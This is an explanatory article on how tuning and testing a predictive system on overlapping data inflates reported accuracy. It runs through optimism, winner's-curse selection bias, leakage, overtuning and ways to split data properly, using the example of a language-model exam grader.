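# Using the same dataset to calibrate and to validate a system: how the overlap inflates reported accuracy, and how to find and prevent it

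## What calibration, validation and overlap mean

Most systems that predict, classify or grade have parts that somebody has to set, such as the cut-off above which a doctor acts on a medical risk score, the list of features in a spam filter, or the prompt (the written instructions) for a language model that marks exam answers. Calibration, in the broad sense, means setting any such part with labelled examples, which are cases where someone already knows the right answer. Validation means estimating how well the finished system will do on new cases. Both need labelled examples, and labels are expensive, so people often use the same examples for both. The resulting accuracy figure is on average too high, because the system has been adjusted to suit those particular examples and will suit new cases less well.

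Calibration data are the labelled examples that influenced any choice in a system. A test set consists of labelled examples used only to estimate the accuracy of the finished system. Overlap means any influence of the test examples on the system under test. It can come from identical items in both sets or from a decision that a developer made after seeing a test score, so two files with no rows in common can still overlap. Overlap causes no software errors. The usual sign, according to *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026), a study of drones that respond to human gestures, is accuracy that looks unusually good.

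### A grader and 200 marked answers

Suppose a developer is building an automatic grader, a language model that reads short answers and marks each one right or wrong. The answers may come from students or from another AI system, and a grader of AI answers is usually called an automatic judge. Human markers have labelled 200 answers. The developer wants to choose one of 20 settings, each with its own wording of the instructions and its own rule for partly right answers, and to know how accurate the chosen setting will be.

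The population here is every answer that the grader will ever have to mark, and the 200 labelled answers are a sample from it. Accuracy on new cases is the share of the population that the grader marks correctly. Nobody can observe it directly, because most of those answers do not exist yet. Suppose, however, that it is exactly 80% for each of the 20 settings. Real settings differ at least a little, but under this assumption no setting is better than any other, and the error in a reported accuracy is its difference from 80%.

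An accuracy of 80% corresponds to 160 correct marks out of 200, but the sample may by chance contain more answers that suit one setting than another. One setting might mark 150 correctly (75%) and another 170 (85%). If the developer keeps the second setting and reports 85%, that figure is its apparent accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the data used to build or tune the system. The grader will still mark only about 800 of the next 1,000 answers correctly.

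Optimism is the average amount by which apparent accuracy exceeds accuracy on new cases, taken over the samples the developer might have drawn. The apparent accuracy from a single sample can therefore be right, or even too low, by luck. Medical statisticians use nearly the same terms. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) defines apparent performance as performance in the data used to develop the model, and describes it as typically optimistic unless the dataset is very large.

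### How the words vary between fields

Machine learning researchers normally divide their labelled data into three sets. They fit the model to a training set, compare versions and adjust settings on a validation set, and keep a test set for the final evaluation. The validation set in this scheme is calibration data. In medical statistics, however, "validation" usually means testing. Kleppe (2021) points out this difference in *Performance estimation and generalisation* and gives "tune subset" as a possible name for the validation set.

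| Where | Data that help to tune the system | Data that only test it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | validation set | test set |
| Medical statistics | development data | validation data |
| FDA draft guidance for medical devices | tuning data, a part of development | test data, for validation |

The kind of journal does not seem to indicate what a paper means by "validation". Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, read 201 papers on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, for diagnosis from medical images. The word meant tuning alone in 118 of them, testing alone in 74, and both in 9. The share that meant tuning was almost identical in medical journals (58.8%) and other journals (58.3%). One paper had 400 cases for training, 45 for "validation" and 95 for an independent test. Another used a "tuning set" to select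 the best model and a "validation set" to evaluate it. So a "validation accuracy" from the first paper would be a score that had already influenced the system, while one from the second would be a fair estimate of performance. Kim and colleagues suspect that the mixed usage leads readers to overestimate performance, but they did not measure whether it does.

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for companies that seek to market medical devices, acknowledges that AI developers often use "validation" for tuning, and asks companies to avoid that use in their submissions. The agency uses the word for evidence that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. In April 2026, the agency still planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive.

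Some statisticians would rather not use the word "validation". Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, preferred "assessment" because "validation" had "a ring of excessive confidence about it". Almost half a century later, *Why did European Radiology reject my radiomic biomarker paper?*, published in that medical journal, advised authors to use "evaluate" because "validate" implies success. Collins and colleagues also worry that people may think a "validated" model has been approved for use in clinics, when it has only been through a study called a validation, which may have been small and may have had poor results.

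"Calibration" also has several meanings. In Collins and colleagues' glossary, it means agreement between the risks a model states and the outcomes that follow. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of dying, and about 20 die, the model is well calibrated for that group. Adjusting stated probabilities to match observed frequencies is called probability calibration, and it is narrower than calibration in the broad sense. The grader's developer would be doing it only if the grader gave a probability that each answer is right and the developer corrected those probabilities. Choosing among the 20 settings is calibration in the broad sense, even if it involves no probabilities. Engineers also use the word for the periodic adjustment of an instrument, and the FDA's draft mentions such procedures too.

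### Four kinds of overlap

The crudest kind of overlap is testing a system on the same items used to fit it, which Kleppe calls by its old statistical name, resubstitution. The error is well known but persists. The systematic review *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* covers 119 studies of clinical prediction models. In eleven, the researchers evaluated the model on its development data, and in nine more the reviewers could not tell what the researchers had done.

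Choosing among settings can inflate reported accuracy even when nothing is fitted. The developer of the grader does this by scoring 20 settings on the 200 answers and reporting the top score. The resulting excess is called selection bias, or the winner's curse. The top setting generally wins partly because it is better and partly because it is luckier, but in this example it is only luckier. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, tested a version that looks almost harmless, which is to train with ten random seeds and report the best result. A random seed is the number that initializes the chance elements in training, so ten seeds give ten slightly different models from one recipe and one dataset. Reporting the best of the ten raised the score in 92% of the datasets, compared with a correct procedure on the same data.

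Testing repeatedly on the same test set inflates reported accuracy more slowly. A developer might test a single setting, see 78%, rewrite the instructions, see 81%, and continue until the figure is good enough to report. The test scores have guided each revision, even though no test answer ever appears in the prompt. This is harder to check than picking the best of several existing candidates, because the developer creates the candidates along the way and often nobody counts them. Kleppe repeats the standard advice from the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. The advice also applies to data from another hospital or country, which are no longer independent once people use them to choose between models. Collins and colleagues describe a variant in which a researcher keeps splitting the data at random until one split gives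 a satisfactory result.

Indirect overlap is the hardest to see, because the calibration data and the test set look separate. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan describe a study of tissue images meant to predict gene mutations in new patients. They report that the training and test data contained different observations of the same patient, so the study measured how well the model did on patients who were already in its training data. The grader would have this problem if one student wrote several of the answers and the developer tuned it on some of them and tested it on others.

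Duplicates have the same effect, and analysts sometimes create them by accident. When one outcome is rare, analysts often oversample, adding copies or close imitations of the rare cases. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same case will probably end up in both the calibration and validation sets. According to *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for science that uses machine learning, this mistake led to exaggerated claims across the literature on predicting preterm birth.

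Leakage is a wider term than overlap. It covers every error in which information that would be unavailable in real use reaches the system or its evaluation. Kapoor and Narayanan discuss a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. This is leakage without overlap, because the result would have been worthless even if the test patients had been kept perfectly separate. Kapoor and Narayanan's own survey found leakage in 17 scientific fields. They sort it into three kinds: poor separation of training and test data, features that the model should not use, and a test set that does not come from the population in question.

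Roth sorts by statistical mechanism instead. Choosing the best-scoring system and checking test results repeatedly both count as selection, duplicates count as memorization, and having records from the same person in both sets counts as a mismatch between the split and the conditions of real use. Neither arrangement is wrong, but knowing the route is more useful to someone who has to trace how test examples got into a system.

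The effect of overlap also depends on what information leaks from the test data. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) distinguishes procedures that use test inputs without their labels from procedures that use the labels, and treats the reuse of whole observations separately. Filling in missing values with the median of all rows, including test rows, uses no labels, while choosing features by how well they match the outcome across all rows does use them. Sharma compared both errors, and three others, with correct versions on the same splits of eight fairly small tabular datasets. The label-free errors made almost no difference. Selecting features with the test labels raised the score on seven of the eight datasets, as did adding copies of a fifth of the test rows to the training data. Sharma still counts the label-free procedures as violations and warns against assuming that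 they are harmless elsewhere.

### Testing on a fresh sample, 1931 to 1951

The usual protection against overlap is to test the system on a sample that played no part in building it, a practice older than machine learning. Cross-validation, for example, splits the data into parts, builds a system from all but one part and tests it on that part, repeating this for each part. Statisticians developed this method before computer scientists did, and much of the early work came from education and psychology. The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in the online notebook *cross validation* on how many people think computer scientists invented it.

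Stone's account begins with Larson, who in 1931 was studying an educational problem with multiple regression, a method that combines several measurements into one prediction. The multiple correlation coefficient measures how closely such predictions follow the real outcomes. Larson split the sample at random, built the formula on one part, tried it on the other, and looked at how far the coefficient fell. Statisticians call this fall shrinkage. The statistics reference page *Shrinkage* explains that it is smaller when the sample is large and the predictors are few. (Medical statisticians also use "shrinkage" for deliberately weakening a model's predictors to guard against overfitting, which means fitting quirks in the development data.) Stone judged Larson's inferences from these falls statistically reckless, but they prompted Wherry to work out the adjusted multiple correlation coefficient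 the same year. It corrects the inflated coefficient by calculation, without a second sample. The two main responses to overlap, fresh data and a computed correction, therefore both date from 1931.

Investigators have used different names for the sample used to construct a predictor and the sample used to check it. In Horst's 1941 attempt to predict success in marriage, these were the "original" and "check" samples. Predictions were worse in the check sample, and the size of the drop depended strongly on how Horst had constructed the predictor. Stone also found "construction" and "validation" samples in criminology, sometimes several years apart, and "index" and "follow-up" samples elsewhere.

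A maker of psychological tests tries out many questions, keeps those whose answers correlate with the outcome of interest, and then reports a figure for how well the finished test predicts that outcome. Edward Cureton's 1950 paper, "Validity, Reliability, and Baloney", examined how far that figure can be trusted when it comes from the same people whose answers were used to select the questions. The psychologist Hal Pashler drew attention to the paper decades later in a letter on Andrew Gelman's blog, *A longstanding principle in statistics* (2009). Pashler and three colleagues had found suspiciously high correlations in brain-imaging studies, and Pashler wrote that the problem was the one Cureton had described, with voxels (the small volumes that make up a brain scan) in place of test questions.

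Cureton, Wherry, Mosier and Katzell contributed to a 1951 symposium on "the need and means of cross-validation". At that time the term could mean trying a predictor on a new sample; rotating through all the parts of one dataset became standard later. Stone, who read the 1974 paper to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1973, called scoring a predictor on the data used to choose it "naive assessment". Stone also pointed out that assessing a choice made by cross-validation requires a further layer of left-out cases.

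## Why reusing the data raises the reported score

Scoring a system on the same data used to calibrate it, which Stone called naive assessment, gives too high a score for two reasons. The first is selection bias, which arises because the best of several scores is partly due to luck. The second is that a system fitted to labelled examples picks up some of the chance patterns in those particular labels. Mielke, Berry and colleagues (1997), in *A Single-Sample Estimate of Shrinkage in Meteorological Forecasting*, call this second effect optimizing bias. It can occur without selection, as when a forecaster fits one formula with predictors chosen beforehand.

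### Fitting a system to its own labels

Larson reported in 1931 that theoretical statisticians already expected a multiple correlation to be "deceptively large" in the data that produced the formula. Cureton's 1951 symposium paper gives the reason. Least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, finds the weights that predict best in the sample, which includes chance errors, so "it fits the errors as well as the systematic trends in the data". *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (De Rooij, Pratiwi and colleagues, 2019) reprints both passages.

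A short derivation shows how large the effect is. Suppose there are n cases, and case i has a label yᵢ and a prediction ŷᵢ from the fitted system. Suppose each case also has a second label yᵢ′, drawn independently from the same process and not used for fitting. The apparent error is the average of (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², and the error on fresh labels is the average of (yᵢ′ − ŷᵢ)².

Expanding the squares gives yᵢ² − 2yᵢŷᵢ + ŷᵢ² for the old label and yᵢ′² − 2yᵢ′ŷᵢ + ŷᵢ² for the new one. On average over the samples a researcher might have drawn, the squared terms are equal, so only the products matter. The new label is independent of the prediction, so the average of yᵢ′ŷᵢ is just the average label times the average prediction. The old label helped to produce the prediction, so the average of yᵢŷᵢ is larger than that by the covariance of the two. Averaging over the n cases gives

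optimism = (2/n) × [Cov(ŷ₁, y₁) + Cov(ŷ₂, y₂) + … + Cov(ŷₙ, yₙ)].

The covariance is positive if a label that happened to come out high also pulled its own prediction up. The formula also holds for accuracy. If labels and predictions are both coded as 1 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", the squared error is 1 for each mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate.

In linear regression, each prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, and the weights that the n labels have on their own predictions add up to p, the number of fitted parameters. If the labels have independent noise with variance σ², the covariances between the labels and their own predictions therefore sum to σ²p. The optimism is the average amount by which the squared error on fresh labels for the same cases exceeds the apparent error, which is measured on the labels used for fitting. It equals 2σ²p/n, so it is proportional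 to the number of parameters per case. With 100 cases, 10 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the apparent error averages 0.9 and the error on fresh labels averages 1.1, provided that the true relationship is linear.

An analyst can add the missing amount back, which gives Mallows's Cp. *Estimating Error and Selecting Models*, a chapter of online statistics notes, defines Cp as the apparent error plus 2S²p/n, where S² is an estimate of the noise variance. This correction assumes equal noise in all cases and predictors chosen without looking at the labels. It also covers only fresh labels for the same inputs. For the grader, a second human marker would give most of the 200 answers the same label as the first, so the main uncertainty is which answers were sampled, and the formula leaves that out. For methods without such a formula, analysts can estimate the missing amount by resampling the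 data with the bootstrap.

Mielke and colleagues measure the loss as a ratio instead of a difference. They define shrinkage as the regression's fit to an independent sample divided by its fit to the original one. A shrinkage of 0.9 means that the formula kept 90% of its apparent skill, so higher values are better, whereas Larson used "shrinkage" for the size of the drop. In their simulations, Mielke and colleagues drew samples of 15 to 500 events from populations of about 4,000 weather events. They chose the predictors using the whole population, which kept selection bias out of the comparison.

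Cureton also saw that giving every predictor equal weight avoids the covariance, because the labels then have no influence on the weights. Cureton thought equal weights would probably predict better in a second sample than fitted ones. De Rooij and colleagues found some support for this in later work. In 1959 Lawshe and Schucker compared four ways of weighting test scores, including least squares and plain addition, and found no evidence that any was better than the others.

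### Keeping the best of several scores

To calculate the effect of selection separately, suppose that k settings all have the same true accuracy a, and that a developer scores each on n independent answers. Each score has a standard error of s = √(a(1 − a)/n). For the grader, a is 0.8 and n is 200, so s = √(0.16/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. A single setting will score between about 74.5% and 85.5% in 95 samples out of 100.

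The developer keeps the largest of the k scores. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the largest averages

a + s × Eₖ,

where Eₖ is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For 20 draws it is 1.87. The best of the 20 settings therefore reports on average 80 + 2.8 × 1.87, or about 85.3%, although every one of them is an 80% grader. The table gives the excess in percentage points for other cases.

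| Settings compared | Eₖ | 200 answers, independent scores | 200 answers, scores correlated at 0.5 | 2,000 answers, independent scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 2.9 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few comparisons. Trying 20 settings instead of one adds 5.3 points to the reported score, and trying 1,000 instead of 20 adds only another 3.9. Using ten times as many labelled answers divides the inflation by about 3.2, the square root of ten.

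Independence is the least realistic assumption here, because all the settings mark the same 200 answers, and an answer that is hard for one setting is usually hard for the others. Suppose the scores of any two settings have correlation ρ. Each score then consists of a part shared by all settings and an individual part with standard error s√(1 − ρ). Only the individual part contributes to the excess, because the shared part raises or lowers all the scores together. The excess is therefore s√(1 − ρ) × Eₖ, which falls from 5.3 points to about 3.7 when ρ = 0.5.

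A developer can estimate the correlation by counting the answers that two settings mark differently. Two independent settings that are each 80% accurate will differ on about 32% of the answers. With a correlation of 0.5, they differ on 16%. If d is the share of answers on which two typical settings differ, the excess is √(d/2n) × Eₖ, which for d = 0.16 and n = 200 gives the same 3.7 points.

The formula gives a worst case because it assumes that all settings are equally good. The luck in the winner's score can never exceed the largest luck among all k scores, and it equals that maximum only if true quality plays no part in which setting wins. If one setting's true accuracy is 90% and the others' is 70%, the best setting wins almost every time, whatever its luck, and its score is nearly unbiased. The normal approximation causes a much smaller error. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the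 true excess for 200 answers is lower than the table's figures by about a tenth of a point for 20 settings and half a point for 1,000.

More data reduces the inflation of the winning score in percentage points, but not in standard errors. If 20 settings are equally accurate and their scores are independent, the best score is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, whether there are 200 answers or 2 million. If the developer puts an ordinary 95% confidence interval around that score, the whole interval lies above the true accuracy about 40% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%.

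*ProxyGuard* (2026), which presents a method for testing whether mechanisms that release randomized data are reliable, reports 5,000 trials with 20 candidates, each of which had to meet three requirements. The target for the total error rate was 5%. Picking the candidate with the strongest statistical evidence and judging it on the same data led to the approval of an invalid candidate in 43.46% of trials. Judging it on sealed data lowered the rate to 3.08%.

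### Accuracy from pure noise

With enough freedom to fit and select, a researcher can find high accuracy in data that contain no information. Cureton gave an early demonstration in his 1950 "Baloney" paper. He made up a psychological test, tossed tags to decide the answers, kept the questions that happened to agree with students' grades, and found that the resulting test correlated strongly with those same grades.

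Simon, Radmacher and colleagues (2003) did something similar for cancer research in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data*. Scientists were trying to diagnose patients from gene-expression profiles, which record how active thousands of genes are in a tissue sample. The team generated 20 profiles of 6,000 random values each, all from the same distribution, and arbitrarily labeled ten of them class 1 and ten class 2. No predictor can do better than guessing on such data, so an unbiased test should find about 10 errors in 20.

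*Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* (Simon, 2003) reports a test on simulated datasets of 20 profiles each. A predictor built from all 20 profiles and tested on the same 20 made no errors in 98.2% of the datasets, and never more than one. When the team used cross-validation, leaving out one profile at a time, but chose the genes beforehand using all 20, the predictor still made no errors in 90.2% of the datasets. The median rose to 11 errors only when the team chose the genes again each time, without the left-out profile.

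The middle procedure fails because the left-out profile had already helped to choose the genes. Among 6,000 random genes, about 60 will differ between two arbitrary groups at the 1% significance level. The researcher keeps these genes, and they classify the left-out profile correctly because the researcher chose them for separating the groups with that profile included.

The correct procedure's results also varied widely, from 0 errors to 20. It removes the bias, but 20 cases are far too few to estimate an error rate precisely, and a researcher could still have published a perfect score by chance.

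An example in *Estimating Error and Selecting Models* separates the effect of fitting from the effect of selection. The data have 100 cases and 500 predictors, none related to the outcome, which has variance 1. Forward selection, which repeatedly adds the predictor that most improves the model, picks 25. Leave-one-out cross-validation then estimates the squared error at 0.22, although no model can have an expected error below 1 on these data. For 25 predictors chosen in advance, regression theory gives an expected error between 1.3 and 1.4, because fitting 25 useless weights makes predictions worse. Cross-validation accounts for that fitting but not for the search through 500 predictors, because the search took place before cross-validation and used every case.

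The same thing happens with real data. Simon describes a breast cancer study that tried to predict from gene expression which patients would still be free of disease after five years. Among patients who did stay free of disease, the error rate was 27% (12 of 44) with faulty cross-validation and 41% (18 of 44) with full cross-validation. The investigators published both figures, but the higher one appeared only in supplementary material on a website.

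*Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* reanalyzes SCAN, a method of judging from written statements whether somebody is lying. When the researchers fitted a classifier to SCAN ratings and tested it on the same statements, it seemed to tell lies from truth. With leave-one-out cross-validation, it did no better than chance, so the inflated figure would have changed the conclusion about whether SCAN works.

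### When tuning also makes the system worse

In the grader example, the developer's choice doesn't make the grader worse, because all 20 settings are equally good. When settings differ in quality, noisy scores can also lead a developer to replace a good setting with a worse one.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, showed this happening step by step. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 points each and, for every one, adjusted a classifier's hyperparameters (settings that control how a method learns, such as how strongly it penalizes complexity) to reduce its cross-validation error. Because they had written the rule that generated the data, they could also compute the true error. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout, but the true error fell for roughly 30 to 40 steps and then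 slowly rose, as the adjustments began to fit peculiarities of the 64 points.

They then looked for the effect in 13 standard benchmark datasets. One version of their classifier had a single scale for all input features, and a more flexible version had a separate scale for each feature. The flexible version can copy the simple one by setting all its scales equal, so its best possible performance is at least as good. It scored better on the cross-validation criterion in most of the datasets, but it was significantly better on test data in only one, because its extra scales gave it more ways to fit noise in the criterion. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases and 13 features, the flexible version improved the criterion from 42.6 to 37.0 (lower is better) but raised the test error from 16.7% to 22.8%.

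Cawley and Talbot did not give the effect a formal measure. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, supplied one, and they also credit Ng with noticing in 1997 that the model with the lowest validation error may not have the lowest true error. Their measure follows whichever configuration has the best validation score so far. Suppose the grader's settings really do differ, and that the lead changes hands as follows while the developer tries them one by one:

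| After trying | Setting in the lead | Score on the 200 answers | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 setting | A | 78% | 76% |
| 6 settings | B | 82% | 81% |
| 20 settings | C | 85% | 79% |

Overtuning is the true performance lost by moving on from the best earlier leader, here 81 − 79 = 2 points. Schneider and colleagues use "meta-overfitting" for the gap between the final score and the true accuracy, here 85 − 79 = 6 points. They use "test regret" for the loss compared with the best of all the settings tried, including those that never led. If the developer had discarded a setting with a true accuracy of 83% because it scored badly, the test regret would be 83 − 79 = 4 points.

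To compare overtuning across tasks, they divide it by the largest true improvement over the starting point that any leader achieved. In the table, this gives 2/(81 − 76) = 0.4, so the developer lost 40% of the available gain. They call overtuning severe when this value is above 1, which means the developer would have done better to keep the first setting.

They calculated this figure for tuning runs from seven published studies, which covered many learning methods and datasets and recorded both validation and test performance. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, 70% had a relative loss below 0.1, and about 10% had severe overtuning. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it appeared in more than half of the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

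These percentages leave out the roughly 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001, because dividing by a gain near zero gives meaningless ratios. In some of the omitted runs, the starting configuration may have been the best of all, so the share of severe cases among all runs could be different. Some of the measured overtuning is also probably noise, because the test sets were finite and a later leader can score worse than an earlier one that is equally good.

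Schneider and colleagues then analysed 14,400 runs from one of the seven studies, in which the original researchers had varied the conditions systematically and tried 500 configurations per run. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 cases as with 500. Using five repeats of five-fold cross-validation instead of a single 80/20 split cut the odds by about 38%. The learning method had the largest effect. The odds were five times as high with CatBoost, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, as with the elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. Longer tuning also raised the odds, but by less and less as tuning continued.

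The same analysis includes measurements to compare with the best-of-k formula. When an elastic net was tuned for accuracy on 500 cases, with 100 of them held out for scoring, the winning configuration's validation score averaged 3.0 points above its test score. The winner was also 1.1 points worse than the best configuration tried. The formula would give an excess of about 12 points for 500 independent configurations that all had a true accuracy of 80%. The measured gap was much smaller, probably mainly because configurations of a single linear model make mostly the same mistakes. Retraining the winner on all 500 cases before the test would also have narrowed the gap a little. For CatBoost, the estimated gap was about 5 points. Researchers have also measured this excess in prompt tuning.

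An inflated score can still lead to a good choice of settings. If every setting's score were exactly 5 points too high, the ranking would be correct but the reported accuracy would be wrong. Cawley and Talbot note that a criterion with a steady bias can be better for choosing settings than an unbiased one that varies widely from sample to sample. In their experiments, validation sets of 256 points led to choices much closer to the best one than sets of 64 did. The gap between validation and test scores is the main issue for anyone who publishes the score, but Schneider and colleagues regard it as a side issue for tuning, where scores only rank configurations.

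### When the bias is negligible

Fitting adds little optimism when there are many cases for each adjustable parameter. A regression with 5 parameters and 10,000 cases has an optimism of 2σ² × 5/10,000, or a thousandth of the noise variance σ². De Rooij and colleagues note that the early psychometric papers already linked the problem to small samples, many predictors and weak effects, which were and still are normal in psychological research.

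When a developer selects the best of k independent settings, keeping the excess in its score below δ takes about a(1 − a) × (Eₖ/δ)² labelled examples, where a is the accuracy and Eₖ is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables. For 20 settings at 80% accuracy and an excess of one percentage point, that is about 5,600 examples, or 2,800 if the scores correlate at 0.5. For two settings, about 500 examples are enough even with independent scores.

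The bias is also small if one candidate is far better than the others. If a setting with a true accuracy of 90% is compared with settings at 80% on 2,000 answers, it will almost always score highest, and its score will be close to its true accuracy. Choices that did not depend on the labels, such as a prompt the developer wrote before seeing any of the 200 answers or Cureton's equal weights, add no bias.

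A clinic that wants to know whether a test is nearer 80% or 60% accurate can ignore an excess of 1.7 points, but the same excess matters to a researcher who says that a new method beats an old one by one point, especially after trying 20 versions of the new method and one of the old. Cawley and Talbot found that, on some datasets, the bias from common evaluation procedures was much larger than the differences between the learning algorithms being compared, and that it favoured the algorithms most prone to overfitting in model selection. In all of these calculations, k must also count every version that anyone scored on the data and then abandoned.

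## Listing every choice the data influenced and setting aside a test set

Few people can work out afterwards how many versions of a system they scored. Before splitting the data, an evaluator should therefore list every choice that labelled examples could influence. Seven entries are enough for most systems, and the table shows them filled in for the grader.

| Choice | For the grader | How the 200 answers could influence it |
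|---|---|---|
| Fitted parameters | The wording of the instructions (the developer trains nothing) | The developer keeps the wording that scores best |
| Features | What the grader sees besides the answer, such as the question or worked examples | The worked examples come from the 200 answers |
| Preprocessing | Whether to correct spelling or shorten long answers | The developer keeps spelling correction because the score went up |
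| Exclusions | Whether to drop blank or disputed answers | The developer drops "unclear" answers after seeing which ones the grader got wrong |
| Stopping point | How many settings to try | The developer stops when the score reaches 85% |
| Threshold | The rule for partly right answers | The developer picks the most favourable rule |
| Metric | The share of correct marks, or some other measure | The developer compares several measures and reports the highest |

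If the developer also tried each of the 20 settings with and without spelling correction, and under two exclusion rules, there would be 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 candidates. In the worst case, where the scores are independent, the average excess would rise from 5.3 points to about 6.9. A developer who reported "the best of 20 settings" would be understating the number of candidates tried.

Exclusions and the metric need particular care because they change what the accuracy figure measures. If the developer drops every answer on which the human markers disagreed, an accuracy of 80% describes only the answers they agreed on, but the grader will also have to mark the others once it is in use.

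### Choices that researchers forget

Preprocessing is easy to leave off the list because many researchers do not think of it as tuning. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025) treats every option for preparing data as a hyperparameter, including whether to take logarithms, whether to fill gaps with the mean or the median, and where to cap extreme values. An analyst who tries several options and keeps the best one is tuning by hand, often without realizing it, and so neither reports the search nor allows for it in the evaluation. Software makes the search easier to overlook, because an algorithm's settings are usually arguments of a single function with documented defaults, whereas the options for preparing data are scattered over many packages and have no complete list. Hand tuning also has no formal stopping rule, so the analyst stops when the result looks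 satisfactory or time runs out.

To see how much this matters, the team used data from COMPANION, a German project that tried to group palliative care patients by the resources they need. Each of the 1,449 records covered one phase of a patient's care, and the task was to predict the average cost per day with a decision tree. COMPANION is a good test case because it never found a model that predicted well enough, so any evaluation that makes such a model look good must be wrong.

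Sauer and colleagues split the records at random into two halves, built and evaluated a model using only the first half, then checked it on the second. They did this 50 times for each of 96 combinations of sample size, performance measure, tree algorithm, and way of tuning and evaluating. One way of tuning imitated an inexperienced analyst by making five preprocessing choices one at a time, such as how to add up 17 ratings of symptoms and needs into one score and how to handle entries marked "cannot assess". At each step it kept the option with the lowest error on the data used for fitting.

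Apparent performance was inflated in every combination. The inflation was worst with 362 records and CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. The measure was R², the share of the variation in cost that a model explains. After hand tuning, apparent R² exceeded R² on new data by a median of 0.253 over the 50 splits. The gap was already 0.184 with no tuning, so fitting the tree caused most of the inflation, and hand-tuning the preprocessing added about 0.07. The hand-tuned CART models had median apparent R² values of 0.234 and 0.176 at the two sample sizes. Similar models for palliative care in Australia and the UK had reported 0.17 and 0.27, and people generally considered those viable. The best median R² on new data in any combination was 0.074.

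When the team instead estimated performance by ten-fold cross-validation, tuning on the same records had a limited effect. The cross-validated figures were about as far from the new-data figures for tuned models as for untuned ones, and the largest median excess in R² was 0.018. Sauer and colleagues studied one dataset with a weak signal and a small search, and they do not claim that the result generalizes. They advise against tuning and validating on the same records because nobody can know in advance whether it will be harmless.

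They also recommend that some choices never depend on scores. An option that changes a model's scope or meaning, such as turning a cost into "high" or "low", should be chosen using knowledge of the problem. For the grader, this applies to exclusions and the metric.

### Splitting before any computation

Once the list is complete, the evaluator should split the data before anyone computes anything that could shape the system. A log transformation can safely be applied to the whole dataset first because it handles each case separately, but filling gaps with the mean should wait until after the split because the mean depends on all the cases, including those that will end up in the test set. Sauer and colleagues state the general rule that the only steps safe before a split are those that estimate nothing from the data and come before the first step that does.

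In Sharma's experiments, breaking this rule without using labels did little damage, but following it takes almost no effort and saves the evaluator from arguing about which violations matter.

People can also use data without computing anything. If the grader's developer reads all 200 answers, notices that many students confuse two terms, and writes an instruction about it, the answers later set aside for testing have influenced the prompt. The developer should read only the calibration answers.

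Working out which cases belong together does have to cover the full dataset before the split, but it requires only identifiers and inputs, not labels.

### Keeping related cases on the same side

Assigning single cases at random is correct only if the cases are unrelated. Suppose the 200 answers came from 40 students who each answered the same five questions. A random split would put answers from almost every student on both sides, as happened with the patients in the tissue-image study.

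The right unit for the split depends on what will be new when the system is in use. If the grader will mark next year's students on the same five questions, the developer should split by student, so that all five answers from one student stay on the same side. If it will mark new questions, the developer has to split by question, and five questions are too few to show much about how well the grader will mark a sixth. For an AI agent, the unit may be a family of tasks built from one template or one code repository. For a medical model, it may be the patient or the hospital. The published drone-gesture results came from a split that ignored who was making each gesture.

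The COMPANION records also fall into clusters, and Sauer and colleagues acknowledge that their splits ignored this. Even without tuning, cross-validation underestimated the error on one of the two measures, by up to 2.3 on a typical error of about 43. Cross-validation without tuning should slightly overestimate the error, because it builds each model on less data. Related records on both sides of the split therefore probably biased the cross-validated error in that study more than tuning did.

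Related cases also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. If the grader's results on two answers by the same student have correlation r, and each student contributes m answers, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 100 test answers, five from each of 20 students, and r = 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the test set gives about as much information as 45 independent answers.

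Near-duplicates need the same treatment. Two students may copy the same sentence from a textbook, or a dataset may contain one item twice with different spacing. The simplest approach is to standardize case, spacing and punctuation, look for matches and for pairs that share most of their words, and either delete the extra copies or put them in the same group. Some repetition is a normal part of the population, though. If a question has a one-word answer, hundreds of future students will also write that word. The developer should remove copies created by the way the data was collected and keep repetition that will also occur in use.

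### Splitting by time

If the system will forecast, the test cases should all be later than the calibration cases. A random split would let the developer tune on cases from 2024 and test on cases from 2023, but a real forecaster has no data from the future. If labels take time to form, there should also be a gap between the two sets. Suppose a hospital predicts whether patients will return within 30 days, and the test period starts on 1 January. The label for a patient discharged on 20 December depends on what happens until 19 January, so the developer should leave patients discharged in the 30 days before the test period out of the calibration set.

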